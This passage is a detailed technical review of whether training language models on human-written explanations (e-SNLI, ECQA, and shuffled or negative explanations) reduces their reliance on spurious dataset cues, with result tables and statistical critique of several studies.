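The study covers two sizes each of BART (140 and 400 million parameters), T5 (220 and 770 million) and GPT-2 (345 and 774 million). BART and T5 use one component to read the whole input and another to generate the output, while GPT-2 treats input and output as one continuous text. The standard T5 had already been trained on all of SNLI, so varying the amount of data would have been pointless, and the researchers used a version that had not been trained on it.

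The baseline models trained on labels alone. The others trained on two copies of each example, one with only the label and one with the label followed by a human-written explanation. Because the label always came first, the explanations could affect the predicted labels only by changing the model's weights during training. In early trials, models trained only on the explained copies did worse, and the researchers suspected overfitting to the explanations. The inference training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 SNLI pairs, and the commonsense sets from 1,000 questions to all 7,598.

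For both kinds of model, training stopped when label accuracy on ordinary validation data stopped improving. The cues still predict the labels in such data, so this rule favors models that use them, whether or not they also generate explanations.

Ross and colleagues trained six models with two methods on inference and commonsense questions. They used six training-set sizes and five random seeds for inference, and three sizes and ten seeds for commonsense, which makes 360 training runs for each. Because they repeated each setup with different seeds, their results have standard errors, which the GPT-3 results lack.

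The researchers identified natural cues using the z-statistic from *Competency Problems* (2021), which assumes that "no single feature on its own should contain information about the class label". On this assumption, every correlation between a word and a label is a flaw in the data, even if it reflects something real. For example, SNLI's strongest cue is word overlap between premise and hypothesis, but a hypothesis made up of the premise's words often does follow from it. Some of the hard pairs are therefore just unusual, and a model can get them wrong even if what it learned is reasonable.

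Each commonsense question has its own five options, so there is no fixed set of labels. Here the features are the words in the options, and the statistic measures whether options with a given word are correct unusually often. The highest scores are 3.50 for "fountain" and 3.18 for "music". A question is hard if high-scoring words appear only in its wrong options and easy if they appear only in the right one. There are 372 hard questions and 82 easy ones.

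### Gains with little data, losses with more

The next table shows how many points of accuracy the models gained or lost on the 333 hard SNLI pairs when they also learned to explain. A dash marks a change too small for the study's results chart to print, here less than about 1.3 points.

| Model | 1,000 pairs | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | +1.4 | – | – | −4.5 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
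| T5-base | – | −2.9 | −3.5 | −2.0 | −2.6 | −1.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | +3.6 | +3.1 | +3.6 | +1.3 | −1.4 | – |
| BART-large | +2.0 | +1.5 | – | – | – | – |
| T5-large | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-2 large | +3.6 | – | +2.6 | – | −2.0 | – |

With 50,000 or more pairs, there are six losses and no gains. On the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, there are four losses and no gains at these sizes.

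Explanations raised errors disproportionately on the hard pairs, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they merely made these models a little worse at everything. When BART-base learned from 10,000 pairs, explanations raised its error rate on the ordinary test set from 15.5 to 16.4 percent, an increase of about 6 percent. On the hard pairs, errors rose from 28.9 to 33.4 percent, an increase of about 16 percent. The disproportion was nearly the same for T5-base with 50,000 pairs. In both cases the gap between easy and hard pairs also widened, by 3.2 and 3.9 points, as one would expect if the models had come to rely more on cues. For BART-base, explanations erased almost all the improvement on the hard pairs that came from increasing the training set from 5,000 to 10,000 pairs.

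Explanations do much less harm on the two challenge sets, HANS and the counterfactually edited pairs. At the two largest training sizes, the reported changes on these sets include eight gains and six losses. Five of the six losses come from BART-base and T5-base, the two smallest models. GPT-2 large gained between 2.1 and 3.4 points on HANS at every training size, and BART-large gained on the edited pairs at five of the six sizes. Ross and colleagues' conclusion that explanations tend to hurt robustness in higher-resource settings is therefore based mainly on the hard parts of SNLI's own test set and on the smallest models.

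The low-data gains are also less impressive than they look at first. Here are the full results for BART-large with 1,000 pairs, with standard errors over five seeds:

| Test | Accuracy, labels only | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI test set | 84.62 ± 0.31 | +1.05 ± 0.21 |
| Counterfactually edited pairs | 71.20 ± 0.27 | +1.75 ± 0.34 |
| HANS | 50.18 ± 0.08 | +0.44 ± 0.19 |
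| Pairs that defeat a hypothesis-only classifier | 73.68 ± 0.40 | +1.56 ± 0.40 |
| Hard pairs by word statistics | 73.82 ± 0.85 | +2.04 ± 0.91 |
| Easy minus hard (lower is better) | 14.70 ± 1.50 | −2.04 ± 1.93 |

With five seeds, a change has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The changes on the ordinary test set, the edited pairs and the hypothesis-only set meet this threshold. The other three don't, and the gap between easy and hard pairs, the table's most direct measure of reliance on cues, changed by barely more than one standard error. BART-large clearly became a slightly better inference model, but whether it also relied less on cues is much less certain.

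Adding more labeled pairs helped more than adding explanations. Going from 1,000 to 2,500 pairs without explanations raised BART-large's accuracy on the hard pairs by 3.5 points, to 77.3 percent, while adding explanations to the 1,000 pairs raised it by 2.0 points. For GPT-2 large, the gains were 8.7 and 3.6 points. Someone who can pay workers either to explain 1,000 examples or to label another 1,500 should probably choose the labels, since writing a sentence takes longer than picking one of three options.

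### Larger models within a family

Ross and colleagues report that larger models benefit more from explanations than smaller models in the same family. The pattern is clear for BART, where the base model lost up to 4.5 points on the hard pairs and the large model had no notable loss. It also holds for T5, though for T5-large explanations mostly just did no harm. The evidence from GPT-2 is less convincing because, although the large model did better on HANS, the medium model gained at least as much on the hard pairs at all four of the smaller training sizes.

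Across model families, size didn't predict how much a model benefited from explanations. T5-large has almost twice as many parameters as BART-large but benefited less. The researchers suggest that pretraining may explain the difference, because T5 learned first to restore damaged text and then to continue ordinary text, while BART learned only to restore text and GPT-2 only to continue it. They don't know why this would matter.

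The trend rests on three comparisons, each between two sizes of one model family, and the largest model has 774 million parameters, so it is weak evidence of how a model ten times larger would behave. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained T5-Large and OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to output a label and then an explanation. They tested the models on 19 datasets that differ from the training data, including HANS, but trained no label-only models for comparison. Their scores for label prediction and explanation quality therefore show how well such models transfer to new data, but not whether the explanations affected that transfer.

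### Commonsense questions

Explanations made little difference on the hard commonsense questions. Only four of the 18 combinations of model and training size show a change of a point or more: gains of 3.7 for T5-base, 1.2 for BART-large and 1.0 for GPT-2 medium with 1,000 questions, and a loss of 1.4 for GPT-2 medium with all 7,598. Ross and colleagues consider only the T5-base gain clearly larger than the standard errors. T5-base also gained 3.4 points on the full test set, so it seems to have improved about as much on the hard questions as on the others.

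The gap between easy and hard questions changed more, but in no consistent direction. With all the training data, explanations narrowed it by 5.5 points for GPT-2 large and widened it by 3.9 for GPT-2 medium. There are only 82 easy questions, so each is worth 1.2 points.

The researchers suggest that explanations may have less effect here because the questions contain fewer cues. Even the 43 cues the study counts are doubtful, because its cutoff of $z > 2$ is lenient when many words are tested. About one word in 44 passes it by chance. *CKBP v2* (2023), a paper on a commonsense dataset, applies the same statistic to 3,852 words but corrects for the number of tests, which raises the cutoff to more than 4.5. The leading cues in SNLI, with scores above 50, would easily pass the corrected cutoff. If the answer options contain a comparable number of words, none of the 43 commonsense cues would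 pass, since the highest score among them is 3.50.

The hard questions were no harder for BART-large than the test set as a whole. After training on the labels of 1,000 questions, it correctly answered 49.0 percent of the hard questions and 48.3 percent of the full test set. It did about 20 points better on the easy questions, so the split does capture some difference, but the commonsense results are very weak evidence about reliance on cues in either direction.

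### How far the inference losses can be trusted

SNLI's cues are real, so the inference results deserve more weight. They have weaknesses of their own. A loss of 2.0 points on the hard pairs comes to about seven pairs out of 333. The study's standard errors describe how results vary between seeds, but every seed and every model faced the same 333 pairs, and a different selection of pairs could have given a different average. Suppose that learning to explain changes whether a model is right on one pair in ten. Then the choice of pairs alone gives the difference a standard error of about

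$$\sqrt{0.10 / 333} \approx 0.017,$$

or 1.7 points for a single pair of models. Averaging over seeds reduces this somewhat, though not by as much as it would if each seed came with fresh test pairs. For the same reason, the six losses at the largest training sizes don't count as six independent findings, because a few odd pairs could affect them all.

The hypothesis-only hard set is a useful check because it contains more than 3,000 pairs, about a third of SNLI's test set. T5-base lost between 0.9 and 2.1 points there at every training size except the smallest. BART-base lost 1.3 points with 5,000 training pairs and 2.1 with 10,000, but had no reported loss at larger sizes. So the harm to T5-base looks real, and the harm to BART-base is probably real but smaller than it appeared on the 333 pairs.

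The losses on HANS are the easiest to discount. The largest was 4.6 points, from 55.2 to 50.6 percent, for T5-base with 1,000 pairs. T5-large at the same size lost 1.13 points, from 51.54 to 50.41 percent, with a standard error of only 0.17. But a model that always follows the word-overlap shortcut also scores about 50 percent, the same as guessing, so a change of a point or two near that level shows hardly anything about how a model decides. Only BART-large at 59.3 percent and T5-large at 63.5, both with 100,000 pairs, scored high enough above that level to have a serious loss. Explanations added 2.4 points to the first and left the reported score of the second unchanged.

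Most of the apparent change in robustness goes along with a change in general accuracy. Across all inference settings, the effect of explanations on the ordinary test set correlates at 0.888 with their effect on the hypothesis-only hard set and at 0.763 with their effect on the other hard pairs. Ross and colleagues stress that the match is incomplete, and the disproportionate losses of BART-base and T5-base support them. Still, this is weaker evidence than a direct correlation between a model's predictions and a cue, which the study did not measure.

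### Accuracy losses in larger models

Later studies of larger models found that training on explanations can lower accuracy on ordinary test data, though they did not examine cues. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on 18 tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment analysis and natural language inference. GPT-3.5 wrote 20,000 explanations per task, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer. The model learned to write the explanation before the answer. Compared with training on answers alone, accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks but rose by more than 40 points on each of the four arithmetic datasets.

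Task difficulty accounts for much of this difference. Explanations helped on tasks where label-only training did badly and tended to hurt where it did well. The paper fits a line to this relationship, but the slope must be missing a minus sign, because the printed equation predicts a gain of at least 67 points on every task. With the sign restored, the equation predicts a loss when label-only accuracy exceeds about 84 percent. Similarly, the gains on SNLI came mostly in settings with little data and low baseline accuracy. Some of the relationship is automatic, since a model that already gets 95 percent right can gain at most 5 points.

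Some of the losses also depend on the training settings. On QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora, explanations lowered accuracy by 9.2 points. Searching for better learning rates and training lengths reduced the loss to 4.7 points, so the first figure is about twice what a developer who tunes carefully would see. Losses also persisted with other models and with explanations from stronger models.

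Zhu and colleagues found a benefit on 12 of the 18 tasks in calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 80 percent of the time when its confidence is 80 percent. They sampled ten answers to each question, took the most common one, and used its share of the ten as the confidence. They then sorted the predictions into ten bins $B_m$ by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

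$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $N$ is the number of predictions. On the five tasks where calibration improved most, the average error was 0.506 after training on answers alone and 0.059 after training with explanations. An average gap of 50 points means that the label-only model kept giving the same wrong answer. A model that first writes an explanation has many more chances to vary, so its ten answers disagree more often when it is unsure. The benefit mostly depended on accuracy: according to the paper's other fitted line, calibration gets worse when explanations cost more than about 6 points.

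These results have limited bearing on spurious cues because each test set comes from the same source as its training set. A model that stopped using natural cues would lose accuracy on such data, so a small drop is compatible with a successful defense. Good calibration on such data also doesn't guarantee that a model will be less confident when a cue misleads it.

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, offer a more specific account of what goes wrong. They trained Qwen1.5 models on Chinese tasks such as stance detection and reading comprehension, with explanations from a commercial model. These are the average accuracies on five tasks for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters:

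| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 73.39 |
| Explanation-first | 61.25 |
| Label-first | 68.09 |
| Label and explanation as separate examples | 70.47 |
| Separate examples, with equal weight for labels and explanations | 77.03 |

A larger model didn't solve the problem. With 7 billion parameters, the explanation-first version averaged 80.02 percent and the label-only version about 88.5.

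The last row of the table suggests that the cause is the imbalance in the usual loss, where the many explanation tokens outweigh the label. Shi and colleagues instead averaged the loss separately over label tokens and explanation tokens, then added the two averages. With this change, training with explanations gave accuracy 3.6 points higher than label-only training and 6.6 points higher than training on the same separate examples with the usual loss.

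The label-only copies that Ross and colleagues mixed in bring the loss only slightly closer to this balance. With a one-token label and a commonsense explanation of average length, the two copies of an example contain two label tokens and 29 explanation tokens. If the loss averages over tokens, labels get about 6 percent of the weight. A better-balanced loss might have avoided some of the harm on the hard pairs, but neither study tested this. Shi and colleagues found that adding explanations to training on many tasks improved performance on unseen tasks, but they measured accuracy, not reliance on cues.

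### When the model's own explanation is wrong

A bad explanation can also lead an explanation-first model to a label it would otherwise have avoided. Zhu and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the model with explanations was wrong and the label-only model was right. In 57 the explanation was illogical, in 18 it missed the point, and in 23 it only repeated the question. In one case, the model had to classify the topic of a question asking what position Willie Davis played in baseball. It wrote that the question was about the position played by Willie Davis, then chose "entity" instead of the correct "human being". The label contradicted a sound explanation in only two cases. On the three tasks where the researchers replaced the explanations with meaningless tokens of equal length, accuracy returned to about the label-only level, so the content of the explanations caused the losses.

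Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found a similar failure in an experiment aimed directly at shortcuts. A program builds the sentences in HANS from templates, and Zhou and Tan wrote a matching explanation template for each of 118 sentence templates. For the premise "the psychologist by the programmers saw the essayist" and the hypothesis that the psychologist saw the essayist, the explanation is that the psychologist by the programmers is still the psychologist.

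They trained on about four fifths of the templates, with 1 to 16 examples of each, and tested on familiar and unfamiliar templates and words. Their system has two models based on BERT, an earlier Google language model. The first writes an explanation, and the second predicts the label from the explanation and the original sentences. Because the models are separate, the label predictor gets no benefit from learning to explain, and the experiment tests only what a generated explanation adds to the input.

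A classifier with access to the model-generated explanations always scored below one that saw only the sentences, on both familiar and new templates. Human-written explanations raised accuracy drastically when the researchers supplied them at test time. Part of that rise is uninteresting, because the phrase "we do not know" appears only in explanations for pairs without entailment and so reveals the label.

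The generated explanations were wrong most often when the sentences contained unfamiliar words. In 99 percent of these cases, they mentioned people or places that appear in neither sentence. For example, given a sentence in which chaplains near a singer needed an author, the model wrote about psychologists, a musician and strategists, and ended with "we do not know", although the chaplains did need the author. Training both models on e-SNLI beforehand reduced this share to around 60 percent and improved accuracy on unfamiliar sentences. The classifier without explanations also improved and remained more accurate.

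## The view that the content of the explanations does the work

The most natural reason to expect fine-tuning on explanations to protect a model from spurious cues is the content of the explanations. The argument has three premises. People who explain a label mention the features that determine it. A model can't learn to predict those explanations without representing the features. A model that bases the label on those features needs the cue less.

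### Where the argument can fail

The instructions to the e-SNLI workers make it likely that the explanations mention the right features. Workers had to reuse half of the words they had highlighted. For a contradiction, they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence, and for a neutral pair, they could highlight only words in the hypothesis. In one neutral pair, the premise has a woman standing behind a child in a swing, and the hypothesis has a young mother playing with her daughter. The worker identified what the premise leaves open, writing, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

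Other explanations are less specific. Camburu and colleagues had workers redo 11 percent of the explanations because they followed a template such as "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]." A sentence like that repeats both texts without singling out the relevant words. If the argument is right, such explanations should give little protection. Consistent with this, SBIC, where every inoffensive post has the same explanation, showed little benefit.

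Explanations can also mention the right feature without protecting the model from a spurious cue, if that feature is itself the cue. In SNLI, the word "sleeping" is a naturally occurring cue for contradiction. But if the premise is that people are playing football and the hypothesis is that they are sleeping, a good explanation has to mention sleep.

The next premise is that predicting an explanation requires representing the relevant features. This is plausible because explanations are hard to predict from cues alone, as the hypothesis-only experiment of Camburu and colleagues showed. But a model might represent these features for its explanations without using them to predict its labels.

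Wiegreffe and colleagues tested for such a link in T5-base models that output a label and then an explanation. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the numerical representation of the input and found that labels and explanations broke down at about the same noise level. They also identified the input words that most affected the explanation, masked them, and retrained the model. This lowered label accuracy more than masking random words did, and masking the words most important for the label likewise damaged the explanations. The masking test is more convincing, because noise strong enough to turn the output into gibberish would damage both tasks even if they had nothing in common. However, a model can use the same words for both tasks and still rely on a spurious cue.

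The weakest premise is that the model then relies less on the cue to predict the label. When the model generates the label before the explanation, a perfect cue can bring the label term of the loss close to zero, just as in standard fine-tuning. The loss doesn't require the model to base the label on the features it learned for its explanations.

The explanation-first order looks more promising, because the model has an explanation in front of it when it predicts the label. The network that Camburu and colleagues trained to predict labels from explanations alone was wrong 3.17 percent of the time. With two equally common labels, an error rate that low limits the uncertainty that remains about the label $Y$ once the explanation $E$ is known:

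$$H(Y \mid E) \le -0.0317 \log 0.0317 - 0.9683 \log 0.9683 \approx 0.14.$$

A perfect cue can therefore lower the label term by at most about 0.14, compared with 0.69 in standard fine-tuning. But the cue is also useful earlier in the output. Knowing the label makes it easier to predict the explanation, so a model can use the cue to lower the explanation term instead. By the chain rule, a perfect cue $F$ is worth at least as much over the whole output as it was for the label alone:

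$$I(F; E, Y) \ge I(F; Y) = \log 2.$$

Training on explanations does not make the cue any less useful, so the argument has to be about what else the model learns. A model can use the cue to predict that an explanation of entailment is coming, but not that it will be about leaning and touching. To predict those words, the model has to learn something about the input, and it may then use what it has learned to predict the label.

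Whether the model uses the relevant features to predict labels may depend on what it learns first. If the cue is much easier to learn than the explanations, the model may learn to predict labels from the cue before it has learned the relevant features. This would fit the failure with the "@" sign, but not the large gain with words for women in e-SNLI.

### Explanations that mention one of several matching features

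The best evidence that explanations can determine which feature a model uses comes from outside text classification. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards, to train agents to find the odd one out among four objects in a virtual room. During training, the correct object was unique in color, shape and texture, so an agent could succeed by using any of the three. In the test, one object was unique in color, another in shape and another in texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use.

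Agents trained without explanations chose the object with the unique color 55.4 percent of the time, the one with the unique shape 24.2 percent and the one with the unique texture 15.4 percent. Other agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one feature. Those with explanations about color chose by color 95.5 percent of the time, and the corresponding figures for shape and texture were 87.5 and 86.2 percent.

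All the agents earned rewards under the same rules, and the three sets of explanations differed only in the feature they mentioned. Extra training text can't explain why one group chose by shape and another by texture, though it might have made the agents better learners in general. The agents produced explanations through a separate output that didn't influence their actions, much as a label-first classifier's explanation doesn't influence its label.

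Lampinen and colleagues also trained agents to predict randomly chosen explanations unrelated to the objects in the room. These agents did no better than agents trained without explanations. The researchers ran this control on the ordinary odd-one-out task, where real explanations raised success from 61.9 to 91.3 percent, and on a task in which agents had to experiment to find the relevant feature. They did not run it on the test with three matching features, where it is hardly needed because the three kinds of explanation serve as controls for each other.

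The agents' setting differed from text classification in ways that favored the explanations. A program wrote the explanations from templates that always mentioned the intended feature, whereas human explanations in e-SNLI differ from example to example (one is about leaning and touching, another about mothers and daughters). Without explanations, the agents only moderately preferred color, while GPT-3 followed the "@" sign almost perfectly. On the ordinary task, the agents also made most of their progress in predicting explanations before they mastered the task itself, but a text classifier probably learns a one-word cue long before it learns to write good explanations.

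### Shuffled explanations and planted cues

The main test of the content view for text classifiers uses shuffled explanations. Ludan and colleagues ran it with GPT-3 on CREAK and e-SNLI for three of their four shared cues, pairing each example with an explanation from another example with the same label.

| Dataset and cue | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy, shuffled | Accuracy, real | Correlation, labels only | Correlation, shuffled | Correlation, real |
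|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK, length | 60.4 | 67.6 | 80.2 | 0.847 | 0.457 | 0.325 |
| CREAK, present tense | 74.6 | 75.4 | 80.2 | 0.305 | 0.319 | 0.146 |
| CREAK, embedding cluster | 69.2 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 0.563 | −0.427 | 0.288 |
| e-SNLI, length | 69.8 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 0.467 | 0.382 | 0.291 |
| e-SNLI, present tense | 85.8 | 80.2 | 88.0 | 0.217 | 0.322 | 0.143 |
| e-SNLI, embedding cluster | 70.6 | 77.4 | 88.6 | 0.595 | −0.303 | 0.141 |

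On average, real explanations raised accuracy by 10.25 points and shuffled ones by 2.85, or 28 percent as much. Real explanations did better in all six rows. That percentage is uncertain because there are two conflicting label-only results for e-SNLI with the present-tense cue. Using the lower result, from the main experiment, would raise the average gains to about 11.9 and 4.5 points and the percentage to 38.

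The results without a cue strengthen the case that content matters. On ordinary training data, the models with shuffled explanations scored 86.2 percent on CREAK and 90.0 percent on e-SNLI, about a point higher than those with real ones. With a planted cue, the models with real explanations scored higher, by 7.1 points on CREAK and 7.7 on e-SNLI. If real explanations simply made GPT-3 better at these tasks, they should have had an advantage on ordinary data too.

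The average correlations in the paper seem to contradict this. They are 0.116 on CREAK and 0.134 on e-SNLI for shuffled explanations, compared with 0.253 and 0.192 for real ones, as if shuffled explanations had removed more of the reliance on the cue. But these averages are low only because negative values cancel positive ones. A correlation of −0.427 is far from independence. Averaging the absolute values instead gives a different order:

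| Average absolute correlation | Labels only | Shuffled | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 0.572 | 0.401 | 0.253 |
| e-SNLI | 0.426 | 0.336 | 0.192 |

Real explanations now have the lowest correlation on both datasets and in each of the six rows. Shuffled explanations achieve about 47 percent of the reduction, a larger share than for accuracy.

Both negative correlations belong to the embedding cluster, which is probably not a coincidence. The two clusters are numbered arbitrarily. If the researchers reran the clustering for this experiment and the numbers were swapped, a model that followed the cue as it had in training would show a negative correlation. The alternative is that both models learned to do the opposite of what their training data rewarded, which is hard to believe.

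### What a shuffled explanation still reveals

Shuffled explanations are still partly relevant because they come from examples with the same label and usually reveal it, so the 2.85 points don't establish that irrelevant text helps. In e-SNLI, the explanation alone is nearly always enough to predict the label, and in CREAK, explanations sometimes include the verdict. GPT-3 learned to write explanations such as "This is true, they were German and from Hesse" for a claim about the Brothers Grimm. For a claim that Alan Greenspan was a comedian, it wrote "more of an outlandish statement", which reveals the label but gives no information about Greenspan. *RORA* (2024), a paper on evaluating explanations, calls this label leakage.

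Because the shuffle keeps the label fixed, the input can help to predict an explanation only through the label:

$$p(e \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, p(e \mid y).$$

The best a model can do is guess the label from the input, using the cue if there is one, and then write something typical of that label. It has no reason to learn what distinguishes one entailed pair from another, so the control removes the content that the argument depends on. But a model can still learn general content from the typical explanations of each label, such as that entailment involves one thing implying another, and some of the remaining gain may come from this.

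Ludan and colleagues suggest instead that even irrelevant explanations might "distract" the model from the cue, and they leave this for others to test. A stricter control would draw the explanations from examples with any label, so that the text carried no information about the input or the label. If the gain disappeared, the explanations' general content would account for it better than distraction would.

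Studies of other tasks also suggest that text from the right task retains some value. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained a model to rate conversations and found smaller errors with the original explanations than with random words, even when those words came from explanations for the same score. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), which studied explanations in prompts instead of training data, swapping explanations between examples in the same dataset had mixed effects, while taking them from a different dataset consistently lowered performance. Neither study measured reliance on a cue.

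### Shuffled explanations and natural cues

Shuffled explanations did more harm in the experiments of Ross and colleagues, where the label came first and the cues were natural. They trained four models on 1,000 SNLI pairs with real or shuffled explanations. These are the changes in accuracy for the two larger models, compared with training on labels alone:

| Test | BART-large, real | BART-large, shuffled | T5-large, real | T5-large, shuffled |
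|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI test set | +1.05 ± 0.21 | −0.59 ± 0.37 | +0.26 ± 0.21 | −0.67 ± 0.41 |
| Counterfactually edited pairs | +1.75 ± 0.34 | −2.11 ± 0.45 | +0.62 ± 0.48 | −0.23 ± 0.18 |
| HANS | +0.44 ± 0.19 | +0.86 ± 0.52 | −1.13 ± 0.17 | +3.02 ± 0.98 |
| Pairs that defeat a hypothesis-only classifier | +1.56 ± 0.40 | −1.81 ± 0.50 | −0.10 ± 0.40 | −0.75 ± 0.70 |
| Hard pairs by word statistics | +2.04 ± 0.91 | −2.51 ± 1.60 | −0.42 ± 1.11 | −2.62 ± 1.25 |
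| Easy minus hard (lower is better) | −2.04 ± 1.93 | +4.15 ± 2.85 | +2.06 ± 2.33 | +3.27 ± 2.46 |

For both models, shuffled explanations were worse than no explanations on every measure except HANS. They were also worse than real explanations on every measure, both for these models and for the two smaller ones in the experiment, BART-base and GPT-2 medium. Many of the individual differences are within the margin of error, but the direction is the same in all 20 comparisons.

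The BART-large result fits the content view well. Real explanations helped, and shuffled ones hurt about four times as much on the hard pairs as on the ordinary test set. For T5-large, real explanations made no clear difference outside HANS. The gap between real and shuffled explanations on those other tests comes mostly from harm by the shuffled ones, so it is not evidence that good content protects a model.

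The BART-base results also call for caution. Shuffled explanations lowered its score by 4.7 points on the ordinary test set and 4.4 on the hard pairs, so they seem to have made it worse at inference in general. GPT-3 showed no such loss on ordinary data. Ross and colleagues don't say that they shuffled explanations only among examples with the same label. If they also shuffled across labels, many training examples had a label followed by an explanation typical of a different one, which is a more disruptive treatment than GPT-3 received.

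The exception is HANS, where shuffled explanations raised the scores of three of the four models, and the two larger models scored higher with shuffled explanations than with real ones. The gain for T5-large is about three standard errors from zero, so it may well be real. But T5-large scored only 54.6 percent and BART-large 51.0, so close to chance that these changes are weaker evidence than the others.

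More serious counterevidence comes from a planning task. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes. The models learned to write out the steps of a search algorithm before giving the path. Some trained on the correct steps and others on steps from a different maze. Both groups did much better than models trained on paths alone, and they performed similarly on familiar kinds of maze. On new kinds of maze, the models trained on the wrong steps did better.

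The experiment had no planted cue, and a list of grid coordinates is not an explanation in the sense of e-SNLI. But it does show that intermediate text can improve a model's answers, even on unfamiliar problems, without containing anything true about the problem. A gain from real explanations therefore does not prove that their content is responsible. Testing that requires comparing them with text that lacks the content, and in text classification, real explanations have so far done better in that comparison.

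### Arguments for the right answer and against the wrong ones

Shuffling makes explanations wrong for the examples they accompany. Ross and colleagues also compared explanations that are all correct but differ in what they cover. For a question about where to get a dog, ECQA's positive explanation is that pet stores sell animals. The negative explanation rules out the other options: a dog in the park is probably a stray, a dog at the neighbor's house belongs to the neighbor, and a rug is a floor covering. The freeflow explanation combines both.

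The explanations also differ in length. Positive ones average 29 tokens, negative ones 60 and freeflow ones 62. To separate length from content, the researchers cut the negative and freeflow explanations off at 96 tokens, the maximum for the positive ones. The next table shows the changes in accuracy after training on 1,000 questions with these shortened explanations. Each cell gives the change on the full test set first, then on the hard questions.

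| Model | Accuracy, labels only | Positive | Freeflow, shortened | Negative, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 32.4, 33.6 | 0.0, +1.4 | −1.7, −0.6 | −3.1, −2.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 30.6, 29.2 | +2.3, +0.9 | +3.4, +2.9 | +1.1, +0.9 |
| BART-large | 48.3, 49.0 | +2.2, +2.2 | −3.3, −1.1 | −5.3, −1.7 |
| T5-large | 60.4, 61.5 | +1.2, +2.0 | +1.0, +1.7 | −1.3, −1.6 |

For three of the models, positive explanations did best, negative ones did worst and freeflow ones came in between. The difference between positive and negative explanations was largest for BART-large, at 7.5 points on the full test set. Shortening the explanations hardly changed the results.

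GPT-2 medium departs from this pattern. All three kinds of explanation helped it, and freeflow ones helped the most, with or without shortening. Ross and colleagues say the other models follow a similar trend to BART-large, but GPT-2 medium does not. Its weakness alone can't explain why every kind of explanation helped, because BART-base had almost the same accuracy without explanations and lost accuracy with negative ones.

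The control for length is also weaker than it sounds, because a limit of 96 tokens caps the longest explanations without equalizing the average lengths. Negative explanations average 60 tokens, so most were probably under the limit and left unchanged, which would leave them about twice as long as positive ones on average. Longer explanations reduce the label's share of the loss, so some of the harm could still come from length. Cutting each negative explanation to the length of the positive explanation for the same question would have been a better test.

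If content is responsible, explanations may help simply by adding relevant knowledge, which would not necessarily make a model ignore a cue. Ross and colleagues suggest that an explanation's benefit depends on how closely it relates to the correct answer. A positive explanation mentions the pet store and connects it with getting a dog, so the model may just learn a useful fact about pet stores. A negative explanation is equally valid as reasoning, but most of its words are about parks, neighbors and rugs.

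Positive explanations also did little or no better than shortened negative ones at narrowing the gap in accuracy between easy and hard questions. For BART-large, the gap shrank by 1.9 points with positive explanations and by 1.6 with shortened negative ones, although the positive ones raised accuracy and the negative ones lowered it. For T5-large, the gap grew by about 2.5 points with both.

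## The view that any extra training text or output length would do

When explanations were shuffled across examples, GPT-3 kept about a quarter of its accuracy gain. Text with so little relevance could help during training by keeping the model from overfitting or giving it more to learn from (the supervision account). It could also help at test time by adding computation before the label (the computation account). A model that generates its explanation before the label gets both the extra training text and the extra computation, so the two accounts are easy to confuse.

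*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) uses explanations only as training supervision. A small model learns to output a label when the input starts with one prefix and an explanation when it starts with another. At test time, the user asks only for the label, so any gain must already be in the model's weights.

*Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023), a paper on pause tokens, gives the clearest version of the computation account. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, computes one vector per token in each layer. After 50 tokens of input, it has 50 vectors per layer to use in predicting the next token, however hard the question is. Adding ten meaningless tokens raises that to 60 vectors per layer.

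### Separating supervision from computation

Suppose the input has $K$ tokens, the explanation has $n$ tokens and the model has $L$ layers. A token's vector can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so a label-first model predicts the label from $KL$ vectors, however long the explanation that follows. An explanation-first model predicts it from $(K+n)L$ vectors. If label-first training beats standard fine-tuning, extra computation can't be the reason.

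*SCOTT* (2023), a method for training small models on a larger model's explanations, avoids putting the label first because an explanation that comes after the decision cannot affect it. This makes the label-first order useful in an experiment, since it separates the effect of training on explanations from the effect of generating them before the label. Filler tokens before the label provide the opposite test because they add computation but almost nothing to learn.

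| Training target | Extra supervision | Extra computation before the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label, then explanation | yes | no |
| Label, then random words | mostly noise | no |
| Filler tokens, then label | almost none | yes |
| Explanation, then label | yes | yes |

Length can still matter when the label comes first, but only during training, where a longer explanation reduces the label's share of the loss.

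### Explanations before and after the label

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, ran most of these comparisons on the same models. Mistral-7B-Instruct (7 billion parameters) wrote the explanations used to train three smaller models: GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. The questions came from CommonsenseQA (five options), OpenbookQA (elementary science, four options) and QuaRel (simple physical comparisons, two options). The table below gives test accuracy in percent. The last two columns show results when the words of each training explanation were shuffled into random order.

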